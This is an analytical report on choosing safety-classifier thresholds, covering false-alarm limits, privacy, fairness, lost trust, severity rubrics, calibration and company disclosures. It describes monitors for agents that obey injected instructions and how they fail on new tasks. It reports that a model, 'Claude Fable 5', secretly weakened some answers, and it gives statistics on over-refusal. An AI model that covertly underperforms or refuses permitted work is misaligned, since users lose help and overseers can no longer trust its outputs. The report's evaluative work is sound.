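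A company that takes privacy seriously should therefore use both rules, opening a chat only if it meets the standard of suspicion and the total stays within the limit. It would choose C when distress is rare and B otherwise. After the disaster, this would leave 4,000 people a day without help they would have received under setting A. That may justify raising the limit temporarily, but someone should have to make that decision openly and defend it, which doesn't happen if the threshold changes automatically. If a false alarm only shows someone a needless message, no right is at stake and k alone is the better guide.

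### Limits that come with a guarantee

A company can't observe its true false-alarm rate, so it has to estimate it from a sample of harmless conversations. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of doing this for monitors that check a language model's output as the model writes it.

One method guarantees that the false-alarm rate stays within the limit on average. The company picks the most sensitive threshold at which the number of false alarms plus one, divided by the sample size plus one, is no more than 1%. With 999 harmless conversations, it can accept nine false alarms. But the company might have drawn a misleading sample that sets the threshold too low. With the other method, the company can be sure, with a chosen probability such as 95%, that the threshold it picks meets the limit. By a formula in Gao (2026), *From Probe Scores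 to Alarm Policies*, the same 999 conversations then allow only four false alarms. Gao also gives the smallest usable sample, log(0.05)/log(1 − limit), which rounds up to 59 harmless cases for a 5% limit and 299 for a 1% limit.

A guaranteed limit on false alarms does not limit how many harmful exchanges a monitor misses. In tests by Schirmer and colleagues on two sets of harmful exchanges, all the monitors kept false alarms within the limit. They caught close to 100% of the harmful exchanges when they used a classifier trained for the task, but always less than 80% when they used Llama Guard, a general-purpose classifier.

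The guarantee also fails if the sample differs from the data the system handles in use. Gao monitored an AI agent for signs that it would obey malicious instructions hidden in its material. Two thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10% produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on new tasks. For one of them, Gao calculated that chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 0.2% of the time. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (2025) develops error bounds for when both harmless and harmful items change, and *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) does so for samples containing wrong labels.

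Rights belong to people, and a 1% limit per conversation can mean a much higher risk per person. If errors are independent, someone who has 100 harmless conversations a year has a 63% chance that a reviewer will open at least one of them. Keeping the yearly risk per person to 1% would require a limit of about 0.01% per conversation. In practice errors cluster, so fewer people would be affected, but some of them, such as novelists who write about suicide, would be affected repeatedly. Gao recommends calibrating on whatever unit an alarm harms. Here that unit is the user, so the company would set the threshold from each harmless user's highest score over the year, which requires at least 299 users. Someone would have to read these users' chats to confirm that they were harmless, so the company should ask for volunteers, though volunteers may not write like everyone else.

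A company may also want to limit misses, and there may be no threshold that satisfies both limits. Rava and Gang deal with this by leaving uncertain cases undecided. They tested their method on data from COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The ordinary method kept one error rate under 25%, but the other was well above it. The new method kept both under 25% by declining to classify some defendants, and its guarantee still holds if prevalence changes.

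For a chatbot service, however, leaving a case undecided usually means sending the chat to a reviewer, and the reviewer reading it is the infringement. The guaranteed error rates cover only the cases that the classifier decides. Out of 10,000 harmless chats, it could decide 1,000, wrongly flag 10 of them and meet a 1% limit, while sending the other 9,000 to reviewers. To protect privacy, the company has to limit how many harmless chats anyone opens, for any reason.

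### Whose false alarms?

A company can meet an average limit while one group bears a heavy burden. Suppose 5% of harmless conversations are in a dialect that the classifier handles badly, and setting B flags 10% of those conversations and 0.53% of the rest. The overall rate is 1%, which meets the company's limit, but half of the needless readings fall on speakers of the dialect. Gao found the same pattern on a very small scale. A text-based monitor had a false-alarm rate of 2.67% overall and 14.29% on tasks involving the workplace chat app Slack, where both of its false alarms occurred.

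The company could require every group's rate to be at most 1%. If dialect speakers have ten times the average rate at every setting, a single threshold for everybody would have to be as strict as setting C, and the service would reach 400 fewer people in distress each day. Using C only for dialect speakers would reduce the number reached by just 20 and avoid about 4,500 needless readings, if distress is as common among them as among others and as easy to detect. That is about 225 readings avoided for each person missed, so a company with a k of 50 should make the change even if it doesn't care about equality. The classifier overstates the risk for these users, and a separate threshold corrects this. However, the 20 people missed would also be dialect speakers, so the group would lose some help as well as gain privacy.

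Putting a price on infringements conflicts with treating groups equally when one group really does have more distress. Recently bereaved users, for example, would rightly get higher scores, and a larger share of their harmless conversations would cross any given threshold. To equalise the false-alarm rates, the company would have to demand stronger evidence before helping a bereaved user than before helping anyone else. The dispute over the COMPAS recidivism tool led researchers to prove that, if prevalence differs between two groups, an imperfect classifier can't normally be calibrated for both and also have the same rates of false alarms and missed cases in both. A company has to choose, and the choice should depend on how its response to a flag affects people. Bereaved users may accept more needless offers of help if their distress is more likely to be noticed, but they have less reason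 to accept having more of their conversations secretly read.

Group limits also need more data. A 1% limit with 95% confidence takes at least 299 harmless cases from each group, and the company has to know who belongs to which group. That can mean recording people's religion, ethnicity or health, which is itself an intrusion. The European Union's new regulation allows companies to process such data to detect bias if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be effective. They must restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. This provision doesn't require companies to look for bias in systems that aren't classed as high-risk, so a company that reports only its average false-alarm rate may never learn which users get most of its false alarms.

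## How can lost trust be measured and counted?

A user who learns that a service keeps flagging her harmless conversations may stop trusting it, and so may friends who hear about the flags. To include that loss in k, an operator has to know what these people have stopped trusting, how much trust they have lost and how long the loss lasts.

Trust in a product is the expectation that it will do its job. The patient who no longer expects straight answers about her blood test has lost this kind of trust. Trust in a company is an expectation about how it will behave, such as whether its staff will stay out of private chats. General trust is what people expect of information or strangers, and a scam that gets past a filter can damage it without changing the victim's opinion of the platform. People can judge different parties separately. In the experiment in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective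 AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), participants rate a human adviser, the AI that checks the adviser's work, and the two as a team.

### What each measure misses

Most researchers measure trust by asking people about it. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on humanlike machines, counts 46 studies that used only self-reports and seven that also measured behavior. For trust in a product, *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a three-item questionnaire whose scores vary with a system's trustworthiness and predict whether people intend to rely on it. The scale used in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) separates trust in a system's performance from moral trust, and an operator could ask similar moral questions about the company. For general trust, researchers have long used surveys to ask whether most people can be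 trusted.

Questionnaires have gaps, however. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) warns that people who look back on an interaction may not report how their trust changed during it. Surveys of current users also miss those who have left.

Continued use is easy to count, but people may keep using a system they don't trust. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that people sometimes have to use such a system, for example because their employer provides no other. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 31% of participants said that a chatbot's false statements had seriously damaged their trust. One participant had become "a bit suspicious" but did not use ChatGPT less.

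Whether people follow advice is also an imperfect measure of trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed five reasoning questions with GPT-4.5, which argued for answers the researchers had chosen. In one group, it argued for the wrong answer in the first four conversations, and the students learned the right answer after each. 61% of them still adopted its answer to the fifth question, though they later rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. The researchers had picked a question each student felt unsure about, so many may have followed the assistant because they had nothing better to go on.

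In a trust game, a player decides how many points to hand to a partner, who can return some or keep them all. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in six countries talk to a chatbot and then play a trust game with it (*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*). People sent more messages to the most humanlike version than to the least humanlike one, but entrusted both with about the same number of points. A company that used message counts to measure trust would have thought trust had risen. The conversations covered everyday topics, though, so the game doesn't show whether people would trust the chatbot with a secret.

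### How people react to errors

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) measured trust with bets. Participants saw 60 invented questions, each with an AI's answer and its stated confidence, and bet up to 10 cents on whether the answer was right. After the first ten questions, some participants saw a run of confident but wrong answers.

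| Confident errors | Average bet up to question 40, after the errors | Average bet after question 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 cents | 6.8 cents |
| 1 | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| 7 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 9 | 5.6 | 5.8 |

Five errors lowered bets by about 1.5 cents for the rest of the game. More errors didn't lower bets further, but they did reduce participants' earnings, from 4.0 cents per question after five errors to 2.9 after nine. Participants reacted much less when the AI gave a correct answer with low confidence. This is closer to a refusal classifier blocking an acceptable answer, so a false alarm may damage trust less than a confident mistake.

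Trust in robots can also fall faster than it rises. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), average trust in a robot that delivered building materials rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after a success, then dropped to 57.0 after a failure. An apology with a sad face raised it to 65.6, recovering less than half of the loss. *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024) reports that trust in a bathing robot fell after its first mistakes, then almost fully recovered even though the mistakes continued. People may have thought those mistakes were less serious.

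People can react only to errors they notice. When Jones and colleagues told students the right answers, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded 56% of them in the first conversation but 35% in the fourth. Without this feedback, it persuaded students 48% of the time, compared with 38% for an assistant that was always right. A user who is refused an answer to a harmless question knows at once that the system made a mistake, but a user who gets a plausible wrong answer may never find out. Measuring trust can therefore make false alarms look more harmful than errors users don't notice.

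### Do refusals reduce trust?

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 Americans 18 questions with an AI's responses. The AI refused to answer none, two or four of the questions, and half of the answers it gave were false. Participants disliked the refusals, rating their satisfaction with unexplained ones at about 1.2 out of 5. They preferred false answers to refusals, even though they rated false answers as less accurate than true ones. Yet their overall rating of the system, which included how trustworthy and reliable it seemed, didn't differ significantly with the number of refusals.

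A short explanation raised satisfaction with a refusal from 1.23 to 1.91 when there were two refusals, but only from 1.24 to 1.41 when there were four. The smaller increase could have been due to chance. The explanation may therefore help less as refusals become more common.

This doesn't show that a safety classifier can refuse harmless requests without losing users' trust. The participants hadn't asked the questions themselves, and they saw so many false answers that they may have had little trust to lose. The AI also said that it lacked information or had found conflicting information, whereas a safety refusal can imply that the user has bad intentions. Nahar and colleagues cite earlier research by Pasch, who found that users reacted much worse to refusals on ethical grounds than to ordinary answers.

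### Trust as a stock

If the harm from an error depends on earlier errors, an operator can't give every false alarm the same cost and add them up. Suppose that a user's trust in a chatbot, T, starts at 100. In a week with a false alarm she loses a fifth of her remaining trust, and in a week without one she regains a tenth of what is missing:

- With a false alarm: new T = 0.8 × T
- Without a false alarm: new T = T + 0.1 × (100 − T)

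One false alarm reduces her trust to 80. It recovers to 82 after one week, 83.8 after two, and so on, and after 13 weeks about a quarter of the loss remains. If we count each point of trust missing for a week as one point-week, the total is 20 + 18 + 16.2 + …, or 200 point-weeks.

Suppose she gets a false alarm every week for four weeks in a row. The table compares a user who always stays because she has no alternative with one who leaves for good when her trust falls below 60. The second user would otherwise have stayed for another year, and her trust counts as zero after she leaves.

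| False alarm | Trust afterwards, if she stays | Added cost if she always stays | Added cost if she leaves below 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 200 | 200 |
| Second | 64 | 180 | 180 |
| Third | 51 | 164 | About 4,900 |
| Fourth | 41 | 151 | 0 |

If the harm of a miss is 4,000 on the same scale, k is 20 for her first false alarm and the threshold is about 0.05. For the third, k is about 0.8 if she would leave, so the threshold is 0.55. But without the second false alarm, the third would have left her trust at about 66, and she would have stayed. The harm of a false alarm therefore depends on the others, so a fixed value for each one can't capture it. If the three had come ten weeks apart, her trust would never have fallen below 71.

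An operator could raise the threshold for users who have recently had false alarms, but someone planning violence could exploit this by first writing alarming but harmless messages. Where the system's only action is to show a message, it would be safer to limit how often any one user can be shown a needless one. The model also counts each false alarm as a smaller loss than the last, which is as unfair to a user with no alternative as wellbeing measures are to a woman who has got used to daily abuse.

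People who only hear about an error may lose trust too. Suppose one false alarm in a million becomes a news story that lowers ten million users' trust by one point each. If their trust recovers at the same rate, each user loses 10 point-weeks, or 100 million in total. Averaged over a million false alarms, that is 100 point-weeks per false alarm, in addition to the 200 for a user who had full trust beforehand. Some of the lost trust may be in other companies whose chatbots made no mistake, so the company responsible has little reason to count that part.

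### Valuing trust through life satisfaction

To compare lost trust with distress, the operator has to convert point-weeks into a common unit. Economists have valued trust by comparing how strongly trust and income are each related to life satisfaction. If satisfaction rises by a for each extra point of trust and by b for each unit of the natural log of income, one point of trust is worth as much as multiplying income by e^(a/b). For example, if a is 0.1 and b is 0.35, one point of trust is worth a 33% rise in income.

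In *Well-Being and Trust in the Workplace* (2011), Helliwell and Huang found that trust in management that was one-tenth of the scale higher was associated with as much extra life satisfaction as an income more than 30% higher. In *Trust and Wellbeing* (2011), Helliwell and Wang applied the method to trust in neighbours, the police and people in general. As with the studies of online harm, cause and effect are hard to separate.

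Applying a value for trust from workplaces to a chatbot can produce absurd results. Suppose each point of trust on a 0 to 10 scale, held for a year, is worth 0.1 WELLBYs. The 200 point-weeks lost after one false alarm would be worth about £500 at the Treasury's price. A missed crisis cost £250 in the earlier wellbeing example, so a needless message about crisis support would be twice as bad as leaving somebody in distress. Few people depend on a chatbot as much as employees depend on their managers.

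### Hidden restrictions in Claude Fable 5

The dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 bears on whether concealment damages trust separately from errors. When Anthropic released the model on 9 June, a safeguard secretly weakened its answers to requests about developing the most advanced language models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its technical report on the model, confirms that the safeguard's first version altered the model's capabilities while it was running, and that Anthropic has replaced that version. Under the revised policy, which Anthropic added to the report on 11 June, flagged requests trigger a visible fallback, as biology questions do.

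Anthropic had hidden the safeguard partly to avoid false positives. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a company statement explaining that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because users can probe them, while hidden ones could be narrower and have "very few false positives". The company called its decision to hide the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and was willing to accept more false positives in exchange for openness. It warned that users might see more of them while it refined the classifiers (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

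Two critics also judged that the hidden safeguard did more damage than the visible filters, although it raised fewer false alarms. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that the visible cybersecurity and biology filters seemed quite sensitive and could frustrate users, but that Anthropic was entitled to use them. He considered the hidden safeguard the damaging part. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, similarly thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons for the restriction but had made a serious mistake in how it first applied it.

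Others objected to the restriction itself. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop it, and Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI complained that the company was using its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Telling users about the restriction wouldn't answer that complaint. These critics weren't a representative sample of users, and their posts don't show how much trust changed.

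Laboratory evidence supports the idea that deception damages trust beyond the harm done by the bad behaviour itself. *Promises and Lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) found that people's trust could recover after untrustworthy behaviour if they saw a consistent series of trustworthy actions. When the same behaviour came with deception, trust never fully recovered, even after a promise and an apology. The experiment concerned trust between people, and secretly weakening an answer isn't quite the same as lying. But the experiment compared the same bad behaviour with and without deception, and the Fable dispute offers no such comparison.

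Concealment also makes people suspicious of ordinary mistakes. Students in Jones and colleagues' experiment could tell that the assistant was often wrong, but not whether it was mistaken or following instructions to mislead them. Suppose 5% of Fable's normal answers are disappointing, and every weakened answer is too. If the safeguard affects 0.03% of requests, the chance that a disappointing answer was deliberately weakened is about 0.6%. But Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's estimate that the affected requests came mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If the safeguard affected 3% of an organisation's requests, the chance would be 38%, and its staff would have good reason to doubt any poor answer.

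A company could separate the two effects by randomly assigning volunteers to a visible or a hidden filter, each with a high or a low rate of false alarms. It would then tell everyone what the filter had done and measure their trust in the model and the company. If concealment lowers trust by the same amount at both rates, that loss doesn't belong in k, which includes only the harm from individual mistakes. Including it would overstate the harm from false alarms and raise the threshold, which would reduce false alarms but not the trust lost through concealment.

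## How do existing classifiers grade severity, and can their scores be trusted?

An operator that has put figures on distress, lost trust and infringed rights still needs a classifier whose scores it can use with them. For each item, the threshold rule takes the probability that the item is harmful and the amount of harm that acting on it would prevent. Most safety classifiers give a single number, which their developers variously call risk, severity or confidence. When that number grades severity, it reflects someone's earlier judgment about which harms are worse.

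### Levels written into a rubric

*BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) provides a rubric for each of 11 topics, such as weapons, self-harm and privacy invasion. Each rubric grades a chatbot's replies from level 0, which is safe, to level 4, the most severe. For privacy, a reply that only discusses an intrusion is level 1, general instructions are level 2, detailed instructions are level 3, and instructions that somebody could act on directly are level 4. The levels draw on seven dimensions, including how graphic a reply is and whether it targets one person or a group. The researchers, who consulted ethics specialists, treat harm to a group as worse than harm to an individual, which may understate the severity of harms such as stalking.

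Six people applied the rubrics to 200 replies and agreed moderately well (0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The classifier predicted the severity level with an average F1 of 0.78, compared with 0.54 for GPT-4o given five examples. It classified 97% of level 4 replies as unsafe but only 19% of level 1 replies, partly because Yin and colleagues chose to leave level 1 replies out of the data for teaching it to tell safe from unsafe. Including them had lowered its scores on other benchmarks, whose policies may count such replies as safe. Performance on existing benchmarks therefore influenced where the line between safe and unsafe was drawn.

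*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a score from 0 to 100, divided into five bands from benign to extreme. A platform acts on anything that scores at least 20 under a strict policy, 40 under a moderate one and 60 under a loose one. A language model supplied the training scores by following a written rubric, and in a sample of 1,000 items it agreed with human annotators on 70% of prompts and 63% of replies.

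The researchers then rescaled each score to fit the "safe" or "unsafe" label from the item's original dataset, placing safe items between 0 and 40 and unsafe items between 40 and 100. If the language model gives two similar messages 45 and 55, and the dataset labels the first safe and the second unsafe, their training scores become 18 and 73. The adjustment brought the scores slightly closer to human ratings, but it also let whoever labelled the original datasets decide which side of 40 each message falls on.

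FlexGuard performs well under policies of different strictness. On 4,000 prompts and replies that people had graded, its F1 for prompts averaged 0.82 across the three policies, with a low of 0.78. Qwen3Guard, which Ding and colleagues gave a separate threshold for each policy, fell from 0.83 under the strict policy to 0.67 under the loose one. But "strictness" here means only how severe content must be before the platform acts, and doesn't account for the harm a false alarm causes.

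### Formulas that combine harms

SafetyAnalyst, a system by Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), adds up consequences. For each prompt, a language model lists everyone an answer might affect, how it might harm or benefit them, and how likely, large and immediate each effect would be. The harmfulness score is the sum, over all these effects, of

weight of the action × weight of the likelihood × weight of the extent × discount for delay,

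with benefits counted as negative and given a discount of their own. Multiplying likelihood by size is how one calculates an expected cost, so this design comes closest to the threshold rule. Unlike swing weights, however, its 28 weights come from an algorithm, which chose them to reproduce the labels on 500 prompts, half of them harmful. With these weights, SafetyAnalyst had an average F1 of 0.81 on public benchmarks, while the other systems in the comparison stayed below 0.72.

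The weights are odd if read as values. Defamation has the highest weight, ahead of harm to children and self-harm. "Significant", "substantial" and "major" harms all count the same. A benefit counts for 7.6% as much as a harm, so it would take about 13 benefits to offset one comparable harm. Weights like these can predict labels well without reflecting anyone's priorities. For instance, if the language model lists more effects for harm to children than for defamation, harm to children needs a lower weight to reach the same total. The near-zero weight on unlikely effects is more worrying, because an operator using a high k should act on a small chance of a very grave harm.

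Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SciHazard*, grade chatbots' answers to 2,400 dangerous scientific questions. Their formula is

S = H × R × (E + N)/8.

H is the hazard level of the question, from 1 to 5. R is 0 if the chatbot refuses and 1 if it answers. E and N each range from 1 to 4. E measures how usable the answer is, and N measures how much it adds to what the public can already find. Suppose a chatbot answers a level 4 question with most of the necessary steps (E = 3) but little that is new (N = 2). The score is 4 × 1 × 5/8, or 2.5. The table compares this answer with some alternatives.

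| Answer | H | R | E | N | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the steps, little that is new | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Refusal of the same question | 4 | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Vague answer to the same question | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Complete and novel answer to a milder question | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2.0 |

Splitting harm into parts made experts more consistent. Three doctoral researchers graded answers to 173 questions, spending about an hour and a half on each. Their agreement was 0.57 when they gave a single rating for harmfulness, but 0.81 for E and 0.77 for N. Agreement on the combined score was 0.83, though some of that may be automatic if every expert's score used the same hazard level. The hazard level contains the formula's main value judgement, but it is the part the experts checked least. Three language models, not the experts, set it by vote, and people stepped in only for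 ties and refusals.

Scores under this formula also depend heavily on whether refusals count. OpenAI's o3 refused 82% of the dangerous questions and averaged 0.60, while GPT-5.4 refused only 19% and averaged 1.44. On the questions each model answered, o3 scored higher, averaging 3.37 to GPT-5.4's 1.78. The researchers conclude that models that rely on refusing are very dangerous once someone gets past the refusal. That may be right, but the two models answered different questions, so the second pair of averages isn't directly comparable.

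### Training without a plain refusal

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give the most helpful answer that is still safe. During training, each answer gets a helpfulness score and a safety score, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product. Suppose a detailed but risky answer gets 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, a general answer gets 0.6 and 1, and a bare refusal gets 0.1 and 1. The rewards are 0.27, 0.6 and 0.1, so the model learns to give the general answer.

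A severe violation has a safety score of zero, and no amount of helpfulness can make up for it. Greater helpfulness can offset a minor violation, since an answer with full marks for helpfulness and 0.9 for safety earns the same reward as one with 0.9 for helpfulness and full marks for safety. Whoever decides how far a minor violation lowers the safety score therefore decides how much helpfulness it takes to offset that violation.

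Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 with o3, which had learned to comply or refuse, on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. When the user's intent was unclear, GPT-5's answers were safe nine percentage points more often. The researchers also had a language model grade the unsafe answers on a four-level scale. The scale, which isn't used in the training reward, combines severity with likelihood. On 620 prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many ways besides safety training, but the researchers also found a shift towards milder failures when they compared two smaller models that differed only in that training.

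### Labels treated as quantities

These designs share a weakness with five-point surveys in that their levels are ordered but the distances between them are arbitrary. *Safe for Whom?*, a 2025 paper on evaluating chatbots for real users, rates potential harm from 1 to 7, with death and complete financial ruin both at 7 and a small financial loss at 2. Anyone who averages these ratings treats a death as three and a half times as bad as losing a little money.

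SciHazard's formula multiplies by the severity level, so the numbers assigned to the levels can change which answer looks worse. Level 3 covers serious harm to individuals and level 4 covers high-risk disruption of whole systems, yet level 4 counts for only a third more than level 3. If each level were treated as three times as bad as the one below, the levels would count as 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81. The vague answer to the level 4 question would then score 6.75 and the complete answer to the level 2 question would score 3, reversing their order in the table. The finding that AI research agents score 32.3% higher than ordinary models also depends on the numbering. A developer could avoid this problem by asking a panel how many level 2 answers would be as bad as one level 4 answer.

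OpenAI's four-level scale also merges severity with likelihood. As Yuan and colleagues roughly describe it, harm is "high" if the worst case is severe, and "negligible" if the harm is extremely unlikely. A remote chance of mass deaths fits both descriptions. Even if graders agreed on which to choose, an operator couldn't tell from the level how likely or how severe the harm was.

### Why the threshold rule needs both numbers

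Suppose a needless action causes 1 unit of harm, and timely action prevents 1 unit if the harm is level 1 and 125 units if it is level 4. Two conversations each have a 10% chance of being harmful. In the first, the harm could only be level 1, so acting would prevent 0.1 units on average and cause 0.9, and the system should not act. In the second, there is an 8% chance of a level 1 harm and a 2% chance of a level 4 harm. Acting would prevent 2.58 units on average and still cause 0.9, so the system should act.

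Both conversations have a 10% probability of being harmful, and the most likely level for both is safe, so neither output alone would distinguish them. The operator needs a calibrated probability for each level, and has to decide how harmful each level is.

Classifiers' probabilities can't be used as severity scores. Yin and colleagues found that LlamaGuard3 and BingoGuard were both, on average, more than 90% confident that unsafe replies were unsafe, at every severity level. This average presumably covers only the replies they flagged, since both missed most level 1 replies. The researchers call this overconfidence, but a classifier should be confident that a plain insult is an insult, however mild it is. For 80 of 279 questions with several replies, BingoGuard's probabilities ranked the replies in a different order from their severity.

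### Are the probabilities calibrated?

Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They group items by the classifier's confidence, find the gap in each group between the classifier's average confidence and the share of items it got right, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose a classifier is 95% confident about 80 items and gets 60 right, and is 60% confident about another 20 and gets 12 right. The gaps are 20 points and zero, so the weighted average is 16 points.

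In 2024, *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* tested nine models on twelve benchmarks and reported that all had an average calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, above 10%. The lowest averages were WildGuard's 14.4% on prompts and MD-Judge's 11.4% on replies. Most of the models were overconfident. When attackers disguised harmful requests, WildGuard still classified prompts well, with an F1 of 0.93, but its calibration error was 35%. Some models also judged the question when they were supposed to judge the reply. After the researchers replaced a chatbot's reply with a blank space, Llama-Guard3 gave it a 63% chance of being safe if the question was harmless and 16% if it was harmful.

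Later work shows that much of the overconfidence is easy to correct. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested six general-purpose language models as moderators and found all of them overconfident. Temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every score by the same number, cut their calibration errors by a factor of 2.8 to 6. If the divisor is 3, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.82 and a score of 0.01 becomes 0.18. No score crosses 0.5, so a system that acts at 0.5 behaves as before. But a system that acts at 0.05 would now act on an item that originally scored 0.01. Correcting the scores therefore matters most to operators whose k is far from 1.

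Some newer classifiers start out better calibrated. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, built one that classifies text by whether it looks more like safe or unsafe writing, and report a calibration error of 8.75%, compared with 13.84% for Qwen3Guard. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports 4.3% for a classifier that gives only a label, and 1.5% after temperature scaling. A version that reasons before answering was far less adjustable. Because 99.8% of its scores were practically zero or one, an operator could calculate the right threshold and still have almost no scores near it. When the researchers limited false alarms to 1%, its catch rate fell to about a tenth of what it had been.

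A classifier that is well calibrated on a benchmark can also be poorly calibrated in use, because benchmarks contain a far higher share of harmful items than real traffic. Lek and colleagues' classifier calculates its probabilities as if half of all texts were unsafe. In the chatbot service that screens a million conversations a day, only 0.2% involve distress, so a score of 0.9 from such a classifier would correspond to a true probability of about 1.8%. With a k of 50, the service should act at a true probability of 2%, which corresponds to a score of about 0.91. A threshold of 0.02 on the score would instead interrupt people with as little as a one in 25,000 chance of being in distress.

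Good calibration also does not make a classifier good at finding harm. In Hu's tests, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error of the five ranked models but missed 54% of harmful items, more than any other. Some developers now train models directly to give calibrated probabilities. *ProbGuard* (2026) describes a model that uses the first few words of a chatbot's answer to estimate how likely the answer is to be unsafe. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) tested systems on detecting malicious instructions hidden in text that an AI reads. It reports that Jev, a model trained to give calibrated decisions, was not consistently better calibrated than an ordinary classifier with temperature scaling. To miss no more than 1% of attacks, every system tested had to send more than 91.8% of inputs to a reviewer.

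### Is there a fixed trade-off?

With a single classifier, blocking more harmful prompts generally means refusing more harmless ones. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, put Jev in front of a small chatbot and varied the threshold. At 0.5, the share of harmful prompts that the chatbot answered fell from 73.2% to 2.4%, while the share of harmless prompts refused rose from 1.2% to 10.8%. A second setup blocked only prompts that scored at least 0.9 and checked the chatbot's answers to those between 0.3 and 0.9. It let through 5.6% of the harmful prompts and refused 4.0% of the harmless ones. If one prompt in a hundred is harmful in use, the stricter filter is better only if answering a harmful prompt is more than about 210 times as bad as refusing a harmless one (k > 210). The true figure may be higher, because some answers to harmful prompts are harmless.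 Six of 40 such answers sampled from the unfiltered chatbot were safe.

One model can have lower rates of both kinds of error than another. In the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas, the rate at which models refused harmless prompts was almost uncorrelated with the rate at which they answered toxic ones harmfully across 21 models. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% of harmless prompts and answered 29.71% of toxic ones harmfully, while Llama-3-8B had rates of 11.12% and 0.30%. Qwen-2.5-7B did better than Llama on both measures. More caution raises the first rate and lowers the second, while more skill lowers both, and these effects seem to have roughly cancelled out across the 21 models.

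The two rates could still be related, because with only 21 models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41. The harmful answers were also hard to count. Two language models judged every response. The refusal rates they found for the 21 models had a correlation of 0.99, but the rates of harmful answers they found had a correlation of only 0.36. For Llama-3.1-8B, one judge found harmful answers in 0.11% of responses and the other in 1.12%. A manual check of 50 disagreements doesn't settle which judge was right, because the reviewer reportedly agreed with one judge in 47 cases and with the other in 41, which is impossible if the judges really disagreed in all 50.

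Hu found that models with fewer false alarms tended to miss more. But in the same tests, GPT-5.4-mini had fewer false alarms than Qwen2.5-7B (10% against 15%) and fewer misses (19% against 26%). A company can't defend a high rate of false alarms just by pointing to the harm it prevents if another classifier would prevent as much with fewer, so it should look for that classifier before arguing about k.

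Choosing a model by refusal rates alone can still lead to the wrong choice when harms differ in severity. In the SciHazard tests, o3 refused 82% of dangerous questions and 17% of harmless questions that resembled them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked worse on both measures, refusing 55% of the dangerous questions and 75% of the harmless ones. But when Sonnet answered a dangerous question, its average harm score was 1.98, compared with 3.37 for o3. Across all the dangerous questions, including refusals, o3 still scored lower, at 0.60 to Sonnet's 0.90. o3's lead depends on the spacing of the hazard levels, and it could disappear if the few questions o3 answered were among the most dangerous.

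## What do AI companies' disclosures reveal about the costs they assign?

Setting a threshold commits a company to some value of k, even if nobody there has calculated it, and outsiders can sometimes infer that value from the company's decisions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all published performance figures for their safety systems, but none of the disclosures discussed here gives a cost ratio or any other weights for different harms, and most omit the numbers needed to infer a ratio.

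### Working backwards from a threshold

If a company acts on every calibrated score above t, the threshold formula gives k = (1 − t)/t. But companies rarely publish their thresholds, and their classifiers' scores may be badly calibrated. A safer method is to check how many real conversations scoring just above the threshold are harmful. If 40 of 1,000 are, the company is acting at a 4% chance of harm, so k is about 24.

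An outsider can also compare the chosen setting with its neighbours, which requires the prevalence of harm and both error rates at each setting. In the million-conversation example, this comparison put k between about 22 and 100 for a company that picks B. If the company published only B's results, we would know that B raises 9,980 false alarms and catches 1,400 distressed people. We could then conclude only that k is above about 7, assuming the company thinks using the classifier is better than having none.

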